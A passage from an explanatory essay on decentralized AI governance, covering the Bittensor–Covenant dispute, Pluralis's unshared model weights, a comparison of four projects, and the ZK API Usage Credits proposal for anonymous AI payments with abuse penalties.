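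Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, which reduced their payments just as any other holder's sale would. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism.

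These statements don't settle every point, but Steeves's defence shows that someone who owns a lot of a Bittensor project's tokens can hurt the project without any special privileges. The project's income depends partly on the price of its token, so selling them is enough to do damage.

Steeves did not answer Dare's main charge, that he controls the three people who approve upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that such a group exists. Changes to the network's basic software require keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, which has three. Token holders have no vote on the blockchain, because the developers removed an earlier voting system. Dare was right that a very small group can change the rules for everyone, though the documents don't show that Steeves controls all three keys.

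Bittensor plans to share this power. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), two of the three key-holders would have to approve a proposal within seven days. The proposal would then go to up to 32 others, half of them large token holders and half owners of highly priced subnets, and would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it. Bittensor hadn't launched this system by mid-2026, and its *Network upgrades, in order*, which runs to October, doesn't mention a launch.

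Even if the plan goes ahead, wealthier people will have more votes. A teacher shown in a model's fake videos has no seat, and neither does the nurse. Someone who has invested heavily in TAO has good reason to care about the token's price and much less reason to care whether a model produces such videos.

Bittensor did introduce one form of token-based control in July, called conviction. Holders lock up a subnet's tokens and earn a score that rises with the amount and the time. With a high enough score, they can take the subnet away from its owner. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Steeves intended it first for the three subnets that Covenant had left. The same three keys govern the network's privileged controls, and TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that somebody with access to those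 controls had to switch the takeovers on.

Covenant also kept much of the control over its own project. It chose the training text for Covenant-72B, changed the training schedule partway through and stored the updates with one company, Cloudflare. Participants could join and leave freely, but they had no say in what the model learned. When Covenant quit, it sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million, according to Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, and the price fell sharply, reducing the value of everyone else's tokens.

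Covenant-72B remained available after the quarrel because its weights were already public. The network matters more for the next model. Four days after Covenant left, Steeves had rebuilt its training subnet under the name Teutonic and was promising a model with a trillion weights (TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*). Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that another Bittensor team, Chutes, has demonstrated training with a 176-billion-weight model on four machines connected over the internet. This was a demonstration, not a finished model, but clearly more than one team is able to try. They all need contributors, who expect TAO in return, and in April TAO was worth less than half of what it had been two years earlier. If the price falls far enough, contributors will use their chips for something more profitable.

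### A model that nobody can copy

Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, never gives a contributor the full weights. Since nobody can download the model and run it elsewhere, the network can charge people for using it.

Because participants might try to pool their slices, Pluralis has designed a system that regularly scrambles the slices in matching ways. The whole model still works, but slices copied at different times don't fit together.

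The design has some attractions for critics of open weights. Users couldn't fine-tune away the model's refusals on their own computers, because they would never have the weights. If the model gave dangerous medical advice, the network could in principle correct it for everyone. But machine owners around the world may not agree on a correction, and none of them can switch the model off alone.

The novelist would benefit much less from it, since she would have no copy of her own and the model would disappear if enough participants lost interest. In Stallman's terms, she would have replaced one company's server with servers run by many people. That group may be harder to pressure than a company, which would help the dissident somewhat.

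### The projects compared

The table puts the same questions to four projects. Several answers are inferences from how each system works, especially those about law.

| | Venice | Morpheus | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read a question? | Depends on the mode; in the encrypted mode, nobody if the hardware works | The owner of the machine that answers it | Whoever runs that copy | Possibly the owners of the machines it passes through |
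| Who sets the rules? | Venice, and the developers of its closed models | Each machine's owner, within the network's rules | Covenant during training; afterwards each user | Mostly Pluralis, through the software |
| Who could stop misuse? | Venice, except where it can't read the text | One owner can refuse, but another may accept | Nobody, for private copies | Pluralis or the machines' owners, if they can detect it |
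| Who can change or withdraw the model? | Venice or the model's developer | Each owner, on that machine | Users can change their own copies; nobody can withdraw them all | The network, but no single contributor |
| Who might be legally answerable? | Venice and the user | The user, and perhaps an owner whom someone can identify | The user, and possibly Covenant | The user, and possibly Pluralis |

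Venice offers the best privacy to people without their own hardware, but it is also the easiest to sue. Covenant-72B gives users the most control, and its critics have the least say over how it is used.

Spreading control among token holders may not put a project beyond the law. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose token holders voted on its rules, and ordered it to pay about $640,000. The court treated the token holders who voted as an association that a regulator could sue. The case concerned financial rules and nobody defended it, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat an AI network. But it suggests that people who vote on a network's rules may have some responsibility for it.

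### Paying without a name

Venice can hide a user's identity from a model's developer but still has her account details. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Davide Crapis and Buterin, proposes a way to pay for AI that would hide her identity from the service as well. Crapis leads AI work at the Ethereum Foundation, and the two published the proposal on 10 February 2026, according to BitDegree's *New Ethereum Proposal Targets Private, Spam-Free AI Use*.

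Suppose the dissident wants to spend $100 on a hosted model that charges up to 20 cents per request.

1. Her software invents a secret number and pays $100 into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money. The contract adds a scrambled version of the secret to a public list of depositors.
2. For each request, her software uses a new ticket, numbered from 0. Along with the question it sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider learns that the sender is somebody on the list who can afford the request, but not who.
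3. The provider answers the question, works out the actual cost and sends back a signed refund for the difference.
4. Her software stores the refund and counts it towards later requests.

To use ticket number *i*, she must prove that:

(*i* + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far

With no refunds, ticket 499 is her last, since 500 × $0.20 = $100. If each request actually costs 5 cents, she gets 15 cents back every time and can make 1,997 requests. She then has 15 cents left, which doesn't cover the maximum price of another request.

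The system also has to stop her from using one ticket twice. Each request therefore includes one point on the line *y* = *k* + *a* × *x*, where *k* is her secret, *a* is different for each ticket and *x* depends on the question. If *k* is 7 and *a* is 3, a question with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13. Infinitely many lines pass through that one point, so it reveals nothing about the secret. If she uses the same ticket for a question with *x* = 5, she also reveals *y* = 22. Anyone can then draw the line through both points, find that *y* is 7 when *x* is 0, and use her secret to claim the deposit. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers.

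If it works, the provider can't build a profile. One commenter on the post gave the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant and later about overthrowing the Iranian government. The provider would see both questions but couldn't tell that they came from the same person.

It would still see the text, which may give her away. A former Hugging Face engineer warned that the length and timing of answers could also help a provider group requests by user. Another reply, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, pointed out that the deposit is a public transaction. If the dissident bought her digital dollars on an exchange that knows her name, observers could see, before she asked anything, that she had paid for private AI. Partial remedies suggested in the discussion include hiding the deposit, sending requests through networks that disguise their origin, and having a small local model remove revealing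 details.

Some readers doubted that anyone would want the system, since people who care about privacy can run a model at home. Others replied that the best models need hardware costing tens of thousands of dollars. The system also faces a legal obstacle, because large providers may have to know who is paying them. One participant hoped that privacy-focused services such as Venice would adopt the idea first.

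### Who decides that a request is abuse?

The system can check mathematically whether a user has used a ticket twice, but someone has to judge whether a request, such as one for help with a weapon, breaks the provider's rules. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, the policy stake, which the provider can have the contract destroy if a request breaks those rules. The provider can't keep the money, because then it could profit from false accusations.

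That removes one bad incentive but leaves the provider as judge. The novelist could lose her stake over a torture scene, just as Hugging Face's legitimate questions set off security filters. Crapis and Buterin want penalties recorded on the blockchain so that outsiders can see how often each provider imposes them. If one provider destroyed 5% of stakes and another 0.1%, users could avoid the first. But outsiders couldn't tell which penalties were fair unless somebody published the questions. Even an independent jury would have to read what the user wanted to keep private, and the novelist might have to reveal her identity to complain.

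The post also leaves open how the contract would destroy the right user's stake, since the provider isn't supposed to be able to connect a request with a deposit. One possible solution is to make all users prove, before they withdraw their money, that none of the condemned requests were theirs.

How much a stake deters depends on what the user hopes to gain and how likely the provider is to notice. Suppose the stake is $50 and the provider catches one abusive request in ten. The expected penalty is $5 per request. That might put off the pupil, who has little money and wants only to humiliate someone. A ransomware gang that hopes to make $100,000 from a single request would ignore it. To cancel out that gain, the stake would have to be:

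$100,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1 million

Dissidents are among the people who most need anonymity, but none could pay a deposit large enough to stop serious criminals. Criminals can also make a new deposit each time they lose one.

Destroying money doesn't help a victim either. If the man in Florida had typed his threats into such a service, the provider could still have read them, reported them to the FBI and taken his $50. But unless he had mentioned his name or some other clue, it couldn't have told the agents whom to look for. The penalty suits spam and minor rule-breaking much better than threats to somebody's life.

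Developers have built a demonstration of most of the payment system on a blockchain called Zeko. It leaves out the anonymous limits on use and the penalties because they would make it slower and more complicated.
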